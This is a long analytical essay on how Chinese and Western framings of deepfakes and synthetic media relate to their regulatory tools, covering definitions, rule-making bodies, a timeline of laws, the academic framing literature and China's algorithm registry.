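# How Chinese and Western framings of synthetic media shaped their AI rules

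## What synthetic media is and who makes the rules

Synthetic media are images, sound recordings, videos or texts that artificial intelligence (AI) has generated or altered, such as a picture of an imaginary landscape made from a typed description. The software became cheap and easy to use within a few years, and governments began writing rules for it in 2019. China, the European Union (EU) and the United States started at about the same time but chose partly different legal tools. For example, Chinese regulators keep a register of algorithms that can sway public opinion, while lawmakers in several American states have banned particular uses, such as deceptive videos of election candidates.

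Comparisons of this kind usually set China against "the West", which here means mainly the EU and the United States. The EU has one binding AI law for all its member states, but the United States has no general AI law.

### Deepfakes and deep synthesis

A deepfake is synthetic media that realistically but falsely depicts a real person, place or event. A synthetic video of a finance minister announcing a bank closure is a deepfake if the minister never announced it, but a synthetic image of an imaginary landscape is not. The word combines "fake" with the "deep" of deep neural networks, which are programs with many layers. Meding and Sorge note in *What constitutes a Deep Fake?* (2024) that these networks generate or manipulate the images.

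EU law has its own definition, which is slightly wider than the everyday one. The definition in the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, covers image, audio or video content that looks or sounds like an existing person, object, place, organisation or event and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful" (European Commission, *Article 3*). It does not cover text. The Commission, the EU's executive, reads "existing" broadly. Its guidance, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, includes things that could plausibly exist or have existed, so a convincing film of a flood in an invented town may count. The guidance also takes the audience's expectations into account, so ordinary special effects in a feature film probably won't count, because viewers don't take them for a record of events. Meding and Sorge argue that the definition still leaves the border with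 ordinary photo editing unclear.

Chinese regulation uses the term deep synthesis (*shendu hecheng*), which officials adopted in place of "deepfake". The Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), the provisions on deep synthesis in online services, defines it by technique, as the use of deep learning, virtual reality and other generative algorithms to make text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. It lists six families of technique, covering question-answering programs, voice conversion, face-swapping, music generation and three-dimensional reconstruction, among others. The list also includes image repair, so using AI to mend a scratched photograph counts as deep synthesis, though the result would not normally be called a deepfake.

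The Chinese definition depends on how the content was made, and the EU definition on what a viewer would believe about it. The legal duties don't follow this division, so the definitions don't by themselves show two national outlooks. The Chinese provisions require a prominent label where content might confuse or mislead the public, which depends on its effect on viewers, and the AI Act requires synthetic output in general to be marked, whether or not it is a deepfake.

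### What it would mean for a frame to shape a law

Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defines framing, a concept from communication studies, as selecting some aspects of something and making them more salient to promote a particular account of it. A full frame includes a problem, a cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. Entman's example is American news coverage of the cold war, in which journalists presented a foreign civil war as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral judgement and American support for the other side as the remedy. Not every frame has all four parts, and a single sentence can express several of them.

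A frame can make a difference even when the facts stay the same. Entman's best-known illustration is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other offered a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of those asked, 72 percent chose the certain option. When the experimenters described the same option as one under which 400 people would die, 22 percent chose it.

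Now take a cloned voice that persuades a clerk to transfer a company's money. An official could frame the case as fraud: the problem is the lost money and the stolen voice, the cause is an impostor behind a false account, and the remedy is identity checks, consent rules or a right to sue. Another official could frame the same call as an epistemic threat, meaning harm to people's ability to know what is true, including by making them doubt genuine recordings. The trouble is then that a voice on the telephone no longer proves anything, and the natural remedy is some mark that lets listeners tell real from synthetic. (A label, awkwardly, suits both frames, since it also warns the clerk. Finding labels in a law reveals little about which frame its drafters had in mind.)

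A frame can match a legal tool without having caused lawmakers to choose it. For the frame to have caused the choice, the drafters must have held it before they chose the tool, and it must have steered them by bringing some tools to mind and keeping others out of the discussion. They must also have been likely to choose differently under the same legal constraints if they had held a different frame. Entman gives an example of this steering from the American debate before the 1991 Gulf War. News coverage offered two remedies, war soon or sanctions first with war probably later, and negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait was not treated as a serious option.

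Because a frame in Entman's sense can already contain a remedy, inferring the frame from the finished law and then using it to explain the law is circular. Evidence of the frame has to come from somewhere else, such as earlier drafts, official speeches or press coverage. Finding a frame in a document also doesn't show that it shaped the rules, since Entman warns that a frame in a text need not influence those who read it. Causation could even run the other way. Entman calls the frame in a news text "the imprint of power", a record of which interests won, and a ministry that already runs a system of content control has an obvious reason to describe new problems as ones that content control can solve.

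### Who makes the rules in China

The central body is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, described it as the clear leader among the agencies that govern AI, but thought its position might weaken as regulation moved beyond its core competence, the control of online content. The CAC often acts jointly with other agencies. It issued the deep synthesis provisions with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees telecoms, and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. The provisions give the CAC the coordinating role and leave the two ministries to supervise within their own fields. Five departments signed the April 2026 rules on AI companions and other human-like services, according to the lawyers Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*.

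Most of what these bodies issue is not statute. In China, statutes come from the National People's Congress, the national legislature, or its Standing Committee. Departmental rules come from one or more ministries and need no vote in the legislature. They rank below both statutes and the regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet, and must be based on them. For example, the opening article of the deep synthesis provisions cites three statutes, on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and a State Council regulation on internet services. Their article on penalties mostly refers to existing law. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026) describes the whole body of Chinese AI regulation as departmental rules and less formal "normative documents" under a few basic statutes. China still had no dedicated AI statute in September 2026, as Global Times' *China's top court sets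 rules for AI face-swapping and voice cloning cases* (2026) noted.

This arrangement lets the CAC make rules quickly. It published a draft of the deep synthesis provisions in January 2022 and the final text that November, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By April 2023 it had decided that the provisions were inadequate for chatbots and had published another set of draft rules.

Chinese courts become involved through civil disputes, in which they apply the Civil Code, the statute that codifies personality rights (rights in one's name, likeness, voice, reputation and privacy). In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court ruled in the country's first case on an AI-generated voice, and on 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued its first guidelines for AI disputes. Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) describes both. The Supreme People's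 Court uses such guidelines to instruct lower courts on how to apply existing statutes, and no Chinese court can strike down a statute as unconstitutional.

### Who makes the rules in the EU and the United States

The EU's strongest instrument is the regulation, a law that binds directly in every member state without national legislation. The Commission proposes it, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, amend and adopt it. This process took about three years for the AI Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021. According to the chronology at European Sources Online, Parliament formally approved the Act in March 2024 and the Council in May. National market surveillance authorities handle most enforcement, and fines for breaking the Act's transparency duties can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

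Munch (2026) reports in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that independent experts drew up the code and that signing it is voluntary. The duties it explains are binding whether or not a company signs. Signatories can point to the code to show that they comply, while other companies must prove compliance by other means and can expect more requests for information.

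The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute but many binding state rules, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026). In 2025 Congress passed a national law on intimate images published without consent, the TAKE IT DOWN Act. States acted earlier and on more issues. A survey by IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, lists Texas and Minnesota among the states with laws on deepfakes in elections.

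American judges, unlike Chinese judges, can refuse to enforce a state or federal statute that violates the constitutional guarantee of free speech. The EU's Court of Justice can likewise annul EU legislation that breaches fundamental rights, and legislators write with that in mind. When the EU banned certain AI systems that make intimate images in 2026, it defended the ban in the preamble as a justified limit on free expression.

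### The main rules by date

The table lists rules in order of adoption or issue. It includes two state laws as examples, but there are others.

| Adopted or issued | Where | Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 June 2019 | Texas | Senate Bill 751 | 1 September 2019 |
| 18 November 2019 | China | Provisions on online audio and video services | 1 January 2020 |
| 28 May 2020 | China | Civil Code | 1 January 2021 |
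| 31 December 2021 | China | Provisions on algorithmic recommendation | 1 March 2022 |
| 19 October 2022 | EU | Digital Services Act | 17 February 2024 (in full) |
| 25 November 2022 | China | Provisions on deep synthesis | 10 January 2023 |
| 10 July 2023 | China | Interim measures on generative AI | 15 August 2023 |
| 21 March 2024 | Tennessee | ELVIS Act | 1 July 2024 |
| 13 June 2024 | EU | AI Act | In stages; Article 50 (transparency) from 2 August 2026 |
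| 7 March 2025 | China | Measures on labelling AI-generated content | 1 September 2025 |
| 19 May 2025 | US (federal) | TAKE IT DOWN Act | Platform duties from 19 May 2026 |
| 10 April 2026 | China | Interim measures on human-like AI services | 15 July 2026 |
| 10 June 2026 | EU | Code of practice on AI-generated content | Voluntary |
| 8 July 2026 | EU | Regulation 2026/1744, amending the AI Act | In stages; new bans from 2 December 2026 |
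| 7 September 2026 | China | Supreme People's Court guidelines on AI disputes | On issue |

The EU changed the AI Act's timetable this summer. Most of the Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, as KAN's *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* sets out. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the rules on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 50, which contains the duties on synthetic media, kept its August 2026 date with one exception. Providers whose systems were already on the market must add machine-readable marks to what those systems produce only from 2 December 2026.

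### Three explanations

One explanation for why China and the West chose partly different tools is that they framed the problem differently. On this account, Chinese officials saw fraud, misuse of people's likenesses and a matter of commerce, Western officials saw a threat to shared knowledge, and each side chose tools to fit. A rival explanation is that China's rules grew out of the state's existing controls over the internet and would look much the same however officials had described the problem. A third is that speech law and legislative politics in the West may have ruled out some tools and made others feasible, whatever lawmakers thought the danger was.

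## The view that framing shaped the choice of instruments

The framing view depends on China and the West having framed the danger of synthetic media differently. Scholars have documented the Western framing well and the Chinese framing much less. The claim that these framings shaped the choice of legal tools rests mostly on reasoning about which tools an official with a given worry would choose.

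### Why deepfakes looked like a threat to knowledge

A few law professors and philosophers in North America did much to shape the Western framing. In *Deep Fakes*, the legal scholars Chesney and Citron (2019) made the first broad survey of the harms. Many of these involve ordinary deception, such as a fake video of a candidate that appears the night before an election. But a politician caught on a genuine recording can also call it a deepfake, and the denial becomes plausible to more people as they learn about deepfakes. Chesney and Citron call this benefit the liar's dividend.

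The liar's dividend grows as public education succeeds, because a campaign that teaches people to doubt suspicious videos also prepares them to doubt real ones. Chesney and Citron also argue that when people can no longer settle what happened, power goes to whoever has the most prominent opinion, which suits authoritarian leaders.

The philosopher Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, begins with what recordings did for public life before they were easy to fake. Most of what people know comes from testimony, meaning that somebody credible told them. They can rely on it partly because liars and fools lose their reputations. Rini calls recordings an epistemic backstop because they make it easier to catch liars. Sometimes a recording corrects a false account directly. Richard Nixon's aides told the public for months that he had known nothing of the Watergate cover-up, until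 a tape revealed him ordering the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry. He resigned within weeks. More often no recording is played, but a minister who describes a public meeting knows that someone there may have filmed it, and so has a reason to describe it accurately.

Rini thinks this quiet pressure matters more than the dramatic corrections, and expects deepfakes to gradually weaken it. This would start with what she calls a backstop crisis, in which a damaging recording appears, the person in it says it is fake, experts argue for days, and public opinion splits along party lines. After several such episodes, almost regardless of who was right, people would stop treating any recording as decisive, and speakers would stop worrying that one might catch them out. Rini fears this general distrust more than she fears viewers believing fakes. Gabon is a partial example. Its president, Ali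 Bongo, had a stroke in 2018 and did not appear in public for months. When he appeared on video, some opponents said it was a deepfake. Rini thinks they were probably wrong, but the accusation contributed to a failed coup attempt.

Rini gives four replies to the objection that testimony has survived a century of doctored photographs, such as the picture from which Stalin's retouchers removed one disgraced comrade after another. Recordings grip people more than still pictures do. Forgers with the new software can make a fake overnight to answer a particular challenge. They can also make so many fakes that people give up trying to sort true from false. Finally, people who doubt a photograph usually ask to see the video, so photographs may have kept some authority only because recordings could confirm them.

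Fallis (2020), in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, describes the loss in terms of information, using the philosopher Brian Skyrms's account, in which a signal carries information about an event to the extent that it changes the event's probability. The usual measure is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the event's probability after the signal to its probability before.

Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a senator took a bribe. If the senator did, there is a 50 percent chance that a video of it would surface. If not, the chance of a convincing video is one in a thousand, because faking one would take a film studio. Seeing the video should raise the viewer's estimate to about 98 percent, so the video carries about 3.3 bits of information. If cheap software raises the chance of a fake to one in ten, the same video justifies an estimate of only about 36 percent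 and carries about 1.8 bits. If an innocent senator is as likely as a guilty one to appear in such a video, it carries no information about the bribery.

When fakes are easy to make, genuine videos also lose value as evidence, even for viewers who have never seen a fake. In Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), Fallis said that videos would then be "no more evidential, no more probative, than a drawing".

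Other philosophers think the alarm is excessive. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, doubts that the technology is well suited to making believable political misinformation, and disputes the consequences that Rini and Fallis expect from its spread. Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, argues that deepfakes are much less worrying once we recognize how much trust in recordings depends on social norms, and that the history of doctored photographs offers precedents. This dispute matters little to the framing view, because an exaggerated threat can shape a law as easily as a real one if lawmakers believe in it.

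### What the press made of it

Lawmakers are more likely to have read about these ideas in newspapers than in philosophy journals. Wahl-Jorgensen and Carlson (2021), in *Conjecturing fearful futures*, searched a news database for English-language stories published between 1 January 2018 and 1 July 2019 that ran to at least 500 words and mentioned deepfakes at least three times. After removing duplicates and irrelevant items, they had 387 stories, including 226 from American outlets and 71 from British ones.

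The vast majority of news stories were pessimistic, and they tended to predict that powerful enemies such as the Russian government would use deepfakes to undermine democracy, that citizens would be fooled, and that nobody would trust video again. There were almost no real cases of political harm to report, so journalists imagined detailed ones, such as a fake recording of Donald Trump authorising a nuclear strike on North Korea. Some newsrooms made their own deepfakes to show readers the danger. The Mail on Sunday, a British newspaper, made one in which the actress Emma Thompson appeared to promote Brexit, which she publicly opposed.

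These scenarios reached Congress. At a hearing on 13 June 2019, Adam Schiff, chair of the House intelligence committee, asked people to imagine a hostile state faking a video of a candidate taking a bribe. Texas adopted its law on deceptive election videos the next day. The legislature had already passed the bill, so the hearing cannot have inspired it. But by then the press had been warning about political deepfakes for more than a year, so the order of events fits the framing view. The public was worried too. Wahl-Jorgensen and Carlson cite a 2019 Pew Research Center survey in which 63 percent of American adults said that altered videos and images cause a great deal of confusion about current events.

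Two other studies had similar findings. According to Pawelec (2022), in *Deepfakes and Democracy (Theory)*, Gosse and Burkell's 2020 discourse analysis found that public debate centred mainly on malicious political uses of deepfakes. *Whose dystopia is it anyway?* (Yadlin-Segal and Oppenheim, 2021) examined news coverage from around the world. It found that journalists described deepfakes as undermining a shared sense of social and political reality, blurring the line between real and fake, and being used to abuse and harass women online.

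That third story is a problem for the idea of a single Western frame. Face-swapped pornography dominated the coverage in the first weeks of 2018 and returned at the end of June 2019, when an app appeared that turned pictures of clothed women into nudes. Wahl-Jorgensen and Carlson found the subject in many of the stories they studied but set it aside, because their topic was what deepfakes meant for politics and journalism. Their work describes the civic worry well but can't show that it outweighed concern about sexual abuse. Chesney and Citron discuss extortion, fake sex videos and ruined careers before elections.

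Some scholars combine the two concerns. Pawelec, for example, treats pornographic deepfakes as a form of hate speech that harms democracy by discouraging women from taking part in public life.

The people who spread the epistemic frame also had something to gain from it. Wahl-Jorgensen and Carlson read the coverage partly as a defence of journalism, since a public that can't trust video needs professionals to check it. They make a similar point about the computer scientists whom reporters quoted, whose careers can benefit from dystopian stories. This doesn't make the frame false, but it does suggest that self-interest influenced the choice of frame before any lawmaker had to choose a policy instrument.

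### Changing faces in China

In China people commonly call deepfakes *huanlian*, "changing faces", which describes what happens to the face, while the English word emphasizes that the result is fake. A defender of the framing view could cite this difference as support, although a nickname is weak evidence and Chinese officials preferred a different term, "deep synthesis".

De Seta (2021), in *Huanlian, or changing faces*, traces deepfakes in China to at least 2018, when amateurs were experimenting with machine-learning models. Digital platforms then brought the technology to a wider public. De Seta examines three cases, the first of which is ZAO, a 2019 app that put users' faces into film scenes and provoked a public backlash and a response from regulators. Shen, in *We tested Zao, the viral Chinese deepfake app*, reported that users objected to terms that gave the company global rights to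 their pictures, and an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, linked the worry to payment by face recognition. The other two cases are the trade in deepfakes, in formal and informal markets, and the communities that formed around the technology on Bilibili, a video site.

These stories are about privacy, business and a hobby, not faked news. They roughly fit the framing view, as do more recent events. The Beijing Anti-Fraud Center claimed that certain AI scams succeed nearly every time, according to RADII's *AI Deepfakes Are On the Rise in China*. Tencent, the owner of the messaging app WeChat, urged regulators to "be prudent" with a creative technology, according to MIT Technology Review's *The owner of WeChat thinks deepfakes could actually be good*.

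But the epistemic worry also appears in China. RADII quotes a user of the Chinese social media site Weibo who asked how people could avoid scams "if we can't even trust the reality of someone's face and voice". The user was concerned about fraud, but the point is close to Rini's argument.

Scholars and officials also frame the subject in other ways. In September 2026 Xin Yanyan and Wang Yibo, of the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, wrote about deepfakes for an institute of the state news agency Xinhua. They treated deepfakes as a content safety issue and proposed preventing incidents, controlling the risk while the content spreads, and remedying the harm afterwards. This sounds closer to managing what circulates online than to protecting people's faces or bank accounts.

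None of these studies set out to compare Chinese and Western coverage. The closest is *Artificial intelligence, deepfakes, and wars* (Ahmad, Arif and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 308 articles from 19 newspapers in 19 countries. The coverage described political, ethical, legal, social, economic and security threats, and proposed solutions ranging from software to schooling. But the articles were about the war between Russia and Ukraine, and journalists anywhere who cover a war are more likely to think of propaganda than of livestream shopping. The contrast in framing therefore depends on comparing studies of Western news with a study of Chinese apps and markets. Such different sources would probably give different pictures even if the two publics thought alike.

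### From a frame to a legal tool

Even if the contrast is real, the framing view needs an account of how a picture of the problem turns into a law. A plausible account has four steps. First, an event catches officials' attention, and they decide who the victim is. Second, they infer from that choice what went wrong. Third, they work out where a law could have stopped it. Finally, they look for tools that work at that point and never discuss tools that work elsewhere.

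A Chinese case shows how much it matters who is seen as the victim. In November 2025 the actress Wen Zhengrong appeared to be hosting three livestream sales at once, wearing different outfits and selling different products. Jiang (2025) reported in *AI deepfakes spur calls for more control* that merchants had cloned her face and voice.

If the victim is Wen, the wrong is that nobody asked her, so the law should require consent and let her sue anyone who uses her face without it. If the victims are the shoppers, the wrong is that a seller hid behind a famous face. Investigators then need to know who ran the account, so the law should make platforms check users' identities and keep records that let the police trace a video to its maker.

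A trade official may see nothing wrong with cloned hosts in themselves. KrASIA's *Changing faces* reports that livestreamers' clones were already selling goods on the shopping platform Taobao late into the night while the real hosts rested. An official who wants that business to grow will ask only for the copied person's permission and a label telling shoppers what they are watching.

Now suppose the worry is that viewers can no longer believe any livestream. The victim is the public, and consent doesn't protect it, because a person can agree to a deepfake that misleads everyone else. There is also no obvious person to sue. The tools that come to mind help people tell real recordings from synthetic ones. Governments can fund detection research, teach the public to check what it sees, and promote provenance tools, which attach to a file a record of where it came from. They can also write special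 rules for elections. Elections stand out, on Chesney and Citron's argument, because voters make an irrevocable decision within a short period, so a correction that arrives two days late does little good.

The epistemic arguments do not all support the same tools, however. Someone who fears that viewers will believe fakes has good reason to want detection software. Someone persuaded by Rini should care more about provenance, since removing fakes does little to restore trust in genuine recordings. Media literacy could make matters worse on Chesney and Citron's account, because liars benefit when the public learns how convincing a fake can be.

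There is some evidence that people reason from problem to remedy in this way. The solutions offered in Wahl-Jorgensen and Carlson's sample of stories were detection software, more responsibility for social media companies, digital literacy and a stronger role for professional journalism. *Synthetic Media & Deepfakes*, from CNTI, a research centre concerned with news and technology, gives a similar agenda of labels, standards for authenticating content and public education. The American government's early efforts also fit this pattern. When Chesney and Citron were writing, DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, was already running a contest between programs that make deepfakes and programs that detect them.

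KrASIA draws the international contrast in much the same terms. China responded with rules on consent, disclosure and identity checks, while proposals in the United States leaned towards software. One of its American examples, PhotoGuard, doesn't fit this contrast. It makes tiny, invisible changes to a photograph so that AI models can't easily manipulate it. PhotoGuard is a technical tool, but it protects somebody's picture, which is the Chinese concern on the framing view.

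The clearest support for the general principle that framing shapes policy comes from political theory. Pawelec quotes the political scientist Chris Tenove's remark about disinformation that different understandings of a threat "can be used to design and justify quite different policies". The framing view depends on the word "design", since a policy can be justified after it has been chosen. Pawelec adds that such policies benefit some actors and disadvantage others, which gives those actors a reason to promote the description that suits them.

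### What the record should contain if the view is right

The view makes predictions that evidence could contradict:

- Chinese officials and the Chinese press should have been talking about fraud, stolen likenesses and trade before drafters settled on consent, identity checks and labels. Talk that begins only with the published rules would count against the view.
- Drafters should have left some tools out because nobody thought of them. If the records contain a long discussion of a tool that the drafters then rejected as unlawful or unenforceable, something other than framing made the choice.
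- The same legislature, under the same constitution, should choose different tools when it pictures the problem differently.
- When a new picture spreads, new tools should follow, even where the legal constraints have stayed the same.

American law gives some support to the third prediction. In the TAKE IT DOWN Act, Congress treated publishing intimate images without consent as a wrong against the person depicted and required platforms to deal with such images. States worried about the effect of deepfakes on voters passed election rules. These laws support the idea that frames matter, but they also show that frames can vary by type of deepfake within one country. Framing could explain a difference between China and the West only if a different frame dominated on each side.

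The fourth prediction is harder to check. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 protects people's voices, a concern that the framing view attributes to China. If the view is right, Tennessee's lawmakers were worried about singers before they wrote the act.

Labels are the most awkward case for the framing view. ChinaTalk's *Seedance, Kling and the Chinese AI Video Ecosystem* describes China as essentially the only major country to require labels and traceable marks on all AI-generated video in advance. It reports that most others act only after harm occurs, and that Britain and South Korea criminalise certain uses, mainly sexual ones. (The EU has had its own marking duties since August 2026, so China is now less alone.) On the framing view, one would expect something closer to the reverse, since marking everything synthetic helps people who want to know what is real, while criminalising the making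 of sexual deepfakes protects an identifiable woman. A defender can reply that embedded marks also help the police trace a fraudster, but that makes them as ambiguous as evidence as visible labels are.

The main weakness of this view is that people who frame the problem in much the same way choose different instruments. According to the framing account, Texas and the EU both feared for public knowledge, yet Texas banned certain videos of candidates while the EU required labels and machine-readable marks across all subjects. The news stories in Wahl-Jorgensen and Carlson's sample had the same gloomy narrative but included four kinds of proposed remedy. A frame may narrow the options, but here it left several, so some other factor must have determined the choice among them.

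Chesney and Citron's reasoning suggests that institutions, as well as framing, may have shaped the choice of instruments. They described the threat to knowledge vividly and considered criminal penalties, lawsuits, regulation, economic sanctions and even covert action. Their framing also led them to consider a flat ban on deepfakes, but they rejected it because it would catch harmless editing, because they feared politicised prosecutions, and because they doubted that American courts would uphold it. Speech law was therefore a major obstacle to a ban. KrASIA likewise attributes the contrast it draws to institutions, arguing that China could introduce new rules smoothly because it already had systems for controlling what people post online.

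## The view that older internet controls explain China's rules

Before the term "deepfake" existed, China already registered websites, verified internet users' identities and held platforms responsible for what people posted. The alternative to the framing view is that China's rules on synthetic media are these ordinary internet controls applied to one more technology.

The oldest of these tools is the filing system, or *beian*. A person or company gives the government basic facts about something, and the government keeps the record. China has filing systems for construction projects, published books and the colour of each car, according to Sheehan (2024) in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*. Online, filing first applied to noncommercial websites, while commercial ones needed a licence. The CAC started a filing system for blockchains in 2019, and mobile apps got one in August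 2023 because a law on online fraud required it.

This spread from one technology to the next is good evidence for the rival view, because the worries behind it had so little in common. Blockchains can't be used to impersonate people the way synthetic media can. Lawmakers worried about scams made companies register apps, and officials worried about news feeds made them register algorithms. If such different problems keep leading to the same tool, officials probably don't choose the tool based on how they describe the problem.

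### What a video app already owed the authorities

In January 2019, no Chinese rule yet mentioned face-swapping, but a company launching a face-swapping video app would still have had to know who its users were under the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017. The CAC reused that requirement in its first rules on deepfakes, in November 2019. TechNode's *China targets deepfake content with new regulation* (2019) reports that users had to register with something like a government ID or a mobile phone number.

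The app would also have needed a security assessment. In November 2018 the CAC issued rules for services with "public opinion properties or social mobilization capacity". DigiChina's *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China* (2018) translates them into English. The rules cover forums, blogs, chat groups, short video, live streaming and mini-apps, plus any other service that lets the public voice opinions or could incite people to act together. A company had to assess itself when it launched such a service, and again if new technology or a surge in users greatly changed the service's influence on opinion, or if unlawful material had spread on it. It then sent a report to the local CAC office and the police, who could order a new assessment or inspect the company on site.

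The test is older than the 2018 rules. According to China Justice Observer, the CAC had already applied a version of it to online news services in rules that took effect on 1 December 2017. Sheehan dates the first article on deepfakes in Chinese state media to August 2018. The phrase that now determines which deepfake services must register was therefore in Chinese rules before state media had mentioned deepfakes.

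The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and politics, argued that the 2018 rules were meant to prevent a new technology from causing political disruption, not to make the internet safer for users. In its reading, the "security risks" came from the online population itself.

The 2022 deep synthesis provisions repeat most of the 2018 checklist. The table compares DigiChina's translation of the older rules with the English text of *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

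| Subject | Security assessment rules, 2018 | Deep synthesis provisions, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Users' identity | Check that measures exist to verify it | Verify it by phone number, identity card or similar; no publishing without it |
| Records | Keep logs of accounts, times and network addresses | Keep logs |
| Unlawful content | Have measures to stop it spreading | Review what users put in and what comes out; keep a library of features for recognising it |
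| Complaints | Run a complaints system | Run a complaints system and publish time limits |
| Help for the authorities | Arrange technical and data support for the CAC and police | Give technical and data support during inspections |
| New functions | Assess before launch | Assess under existing state rules |
| Consent of the person shown | Nothing | Prompt users to notify the person and get consent |
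| Labels | Nothing | Mark all output; label conspicuously what might mislead |

Apart from its provisions on consent and labels, much of the 2022 text is predictable from the 2018 rules and not specific to deepfakes.

### The algorithm registry

The CAC created the algorithm registry in its rules on algorithmic recommendation, which took effect in March 2022 and were aimed mainly at news feeds. In December 2016 Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told a business magazine that the company's news app, Toutiao, didn't need an editor-in-chief, because its algorithm matched readers with what interested them. That same month the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, replied that an era of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more. Sheehan thinks the dispute was about responsibility, because the Party had always been able to hold somebody responsible for featuring a story,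 and now an algorithm was making the choice.

A company that files an algorithm with China's registry must identify the person responsible for it and prove that it employs them, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026), which compares the Chinese and British systems.

A provider must file within ten working days of starting a service if its algorithm meets the 2018 test of having "public opinion properties" or a capacity for social mobilisation. The deep synthesis provisions extended this duty to synthetic media providers, including companies that supply the technology to other businesses. Pi and colleagues found that, in practice, the duty applies to every AI service open to the public in China, such as chatbots and image generators, so a face-swapping app has to file even if nobody uses it to discuss politics.

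A filing contains much more than the public sees:

- On the company, it includes the business licence, identity documents, a letter of commitment, and the record or licence for the company's website or app. A company can't complete the newest registration without the oldest one.
- On the algorithm, it describes the data sources, the design and the measures against risk. The registry's user manual also asks which datasets the company used for training and whether the inputs include biometric data, such as faces. The company attaches a security self-assessment, for which the CAC has separate templates for seven kinds of algorithm. Those for generative AI stress national security, misinformation and harmful output.
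- On the product, it states how users reach each function, how many use it each month and how it protects minors.

For each algorithm, the CAC publishes only the name, type, company, product, purpose and filing number. It releases these in batches as Word documents, with no way to search them. It keeps the rest private because of concerns about trade secrets.

Chinese filing systems are supposed to be records, not licences. But in 2023, as generative AI services multiplied, officials running the registry began accepting a filing only once the model seemed safe enough to them. That October a Chinese standards body drafted tests that a model would have to pass before registering. Objectionable content had to make up less than 4 percent of each training dataset, and over 90 percent of the model's answers on sensitive subjects such as politics had to be acceptable. A national safety standard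 followed in 2025. A company filing a large model now also submits its list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions, and goes through rounds of consultation and testing with the local CAC office. Pi and colleagues note that these offline rounds have no explicit legal basis.

Scholars disagree about how closely China's filing system resembles licensing. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* contrasts Sheehan, who thinks regulators treat filing more like licensing, with the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who cites lawyers' observations that many AI firms need only register their security assessments with local CAC offices. Both may be right about different firms, since Pi and colleagues describe a mostly procedural online check for ordinary services and a substantive review for large models. Even the lighter check matters, because it is illegal to offer a service that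 needs a filing number without one, and some app stores now ask for the number before they list an app. Officials also use rewards, and Shenzhen has offered up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm.

Pi and colleagues compiled the CAC's published batches and counted 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations as of November 2025. About 67 percent were generative AI services and another 20 percent were technology supplied for such services, so a registry built for news feeds now mostly holds makers of synthetic media. Tencent had the most entries, with 33. DeepSeek had two, the first listed seven months before it launched the model that made it famous.

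The idea of registering algorithms may have come from outside the censorship system. In 2016 a student died after bogus medical treatment that he had found through an advertisement on Baidu, China's leading search engine. The legal academic Liu Deliang then proposed a registry that would include Baidu's algorithm, since nobody outside the company could tell whether it had rigged the results for money. Liu's proposal, the earliest public one Sheehan found, was about protecting consumers. He later called for companies to disclose their algorithms so that society could supervise them. New York City's directory of the algorithms its agencies use is another possible source, since an expert pointed to it while the CAC was consulting on the recommendation rules.

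Neither account of the registry's origin fits the view that China acted purely out of habit. But older practice seems to have determined how China used the idea, whoever had it first. New York's directory helps citizens see what their government is doing, while China's registry covers private companies and gives the state far more information than it gives citizens.

The nearest Western equivalents resemble New York's. British central government departments have had to publish records of their algorithmic tools since February 2024, but no regulator approves the records, and departments face no penalty for failing to publish them. There were about 80 records by 2025. The Netherlands has a voluntary register, and Canada launched one for its federal government in November 2025. The EU's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk systems, a category that does not generally include software for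 making videos. None of these registers would require a company to file a face-swapping app before releasing it to the public.

### Social stability and the state as guardian

Many scholars think the synthetic media rules inherited the purpose of the older controls as well as their tools. Hine and Floridi argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022 that the rules serve social stability. *The Diplomat* (2023) presented them in the same terms. Sheehan, in an overview for the Carnegie Endowment (2023), called information control a central goal of the rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI, but noted that they contain much else.

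Much of the text of the deep synthesis provisions supports this reading. Article 4 requires providers to keep to "the correct political direction". Article 6 bans fake news and activities that disturb social order or harm the nation's image. Article 11 requires a provider that finds false information made with its service to dispel the rumour and report it to the authorities. Article 15 requires a security assessment for tools that generate scenes touching on the nation's image, even if those tools can't alter a face.

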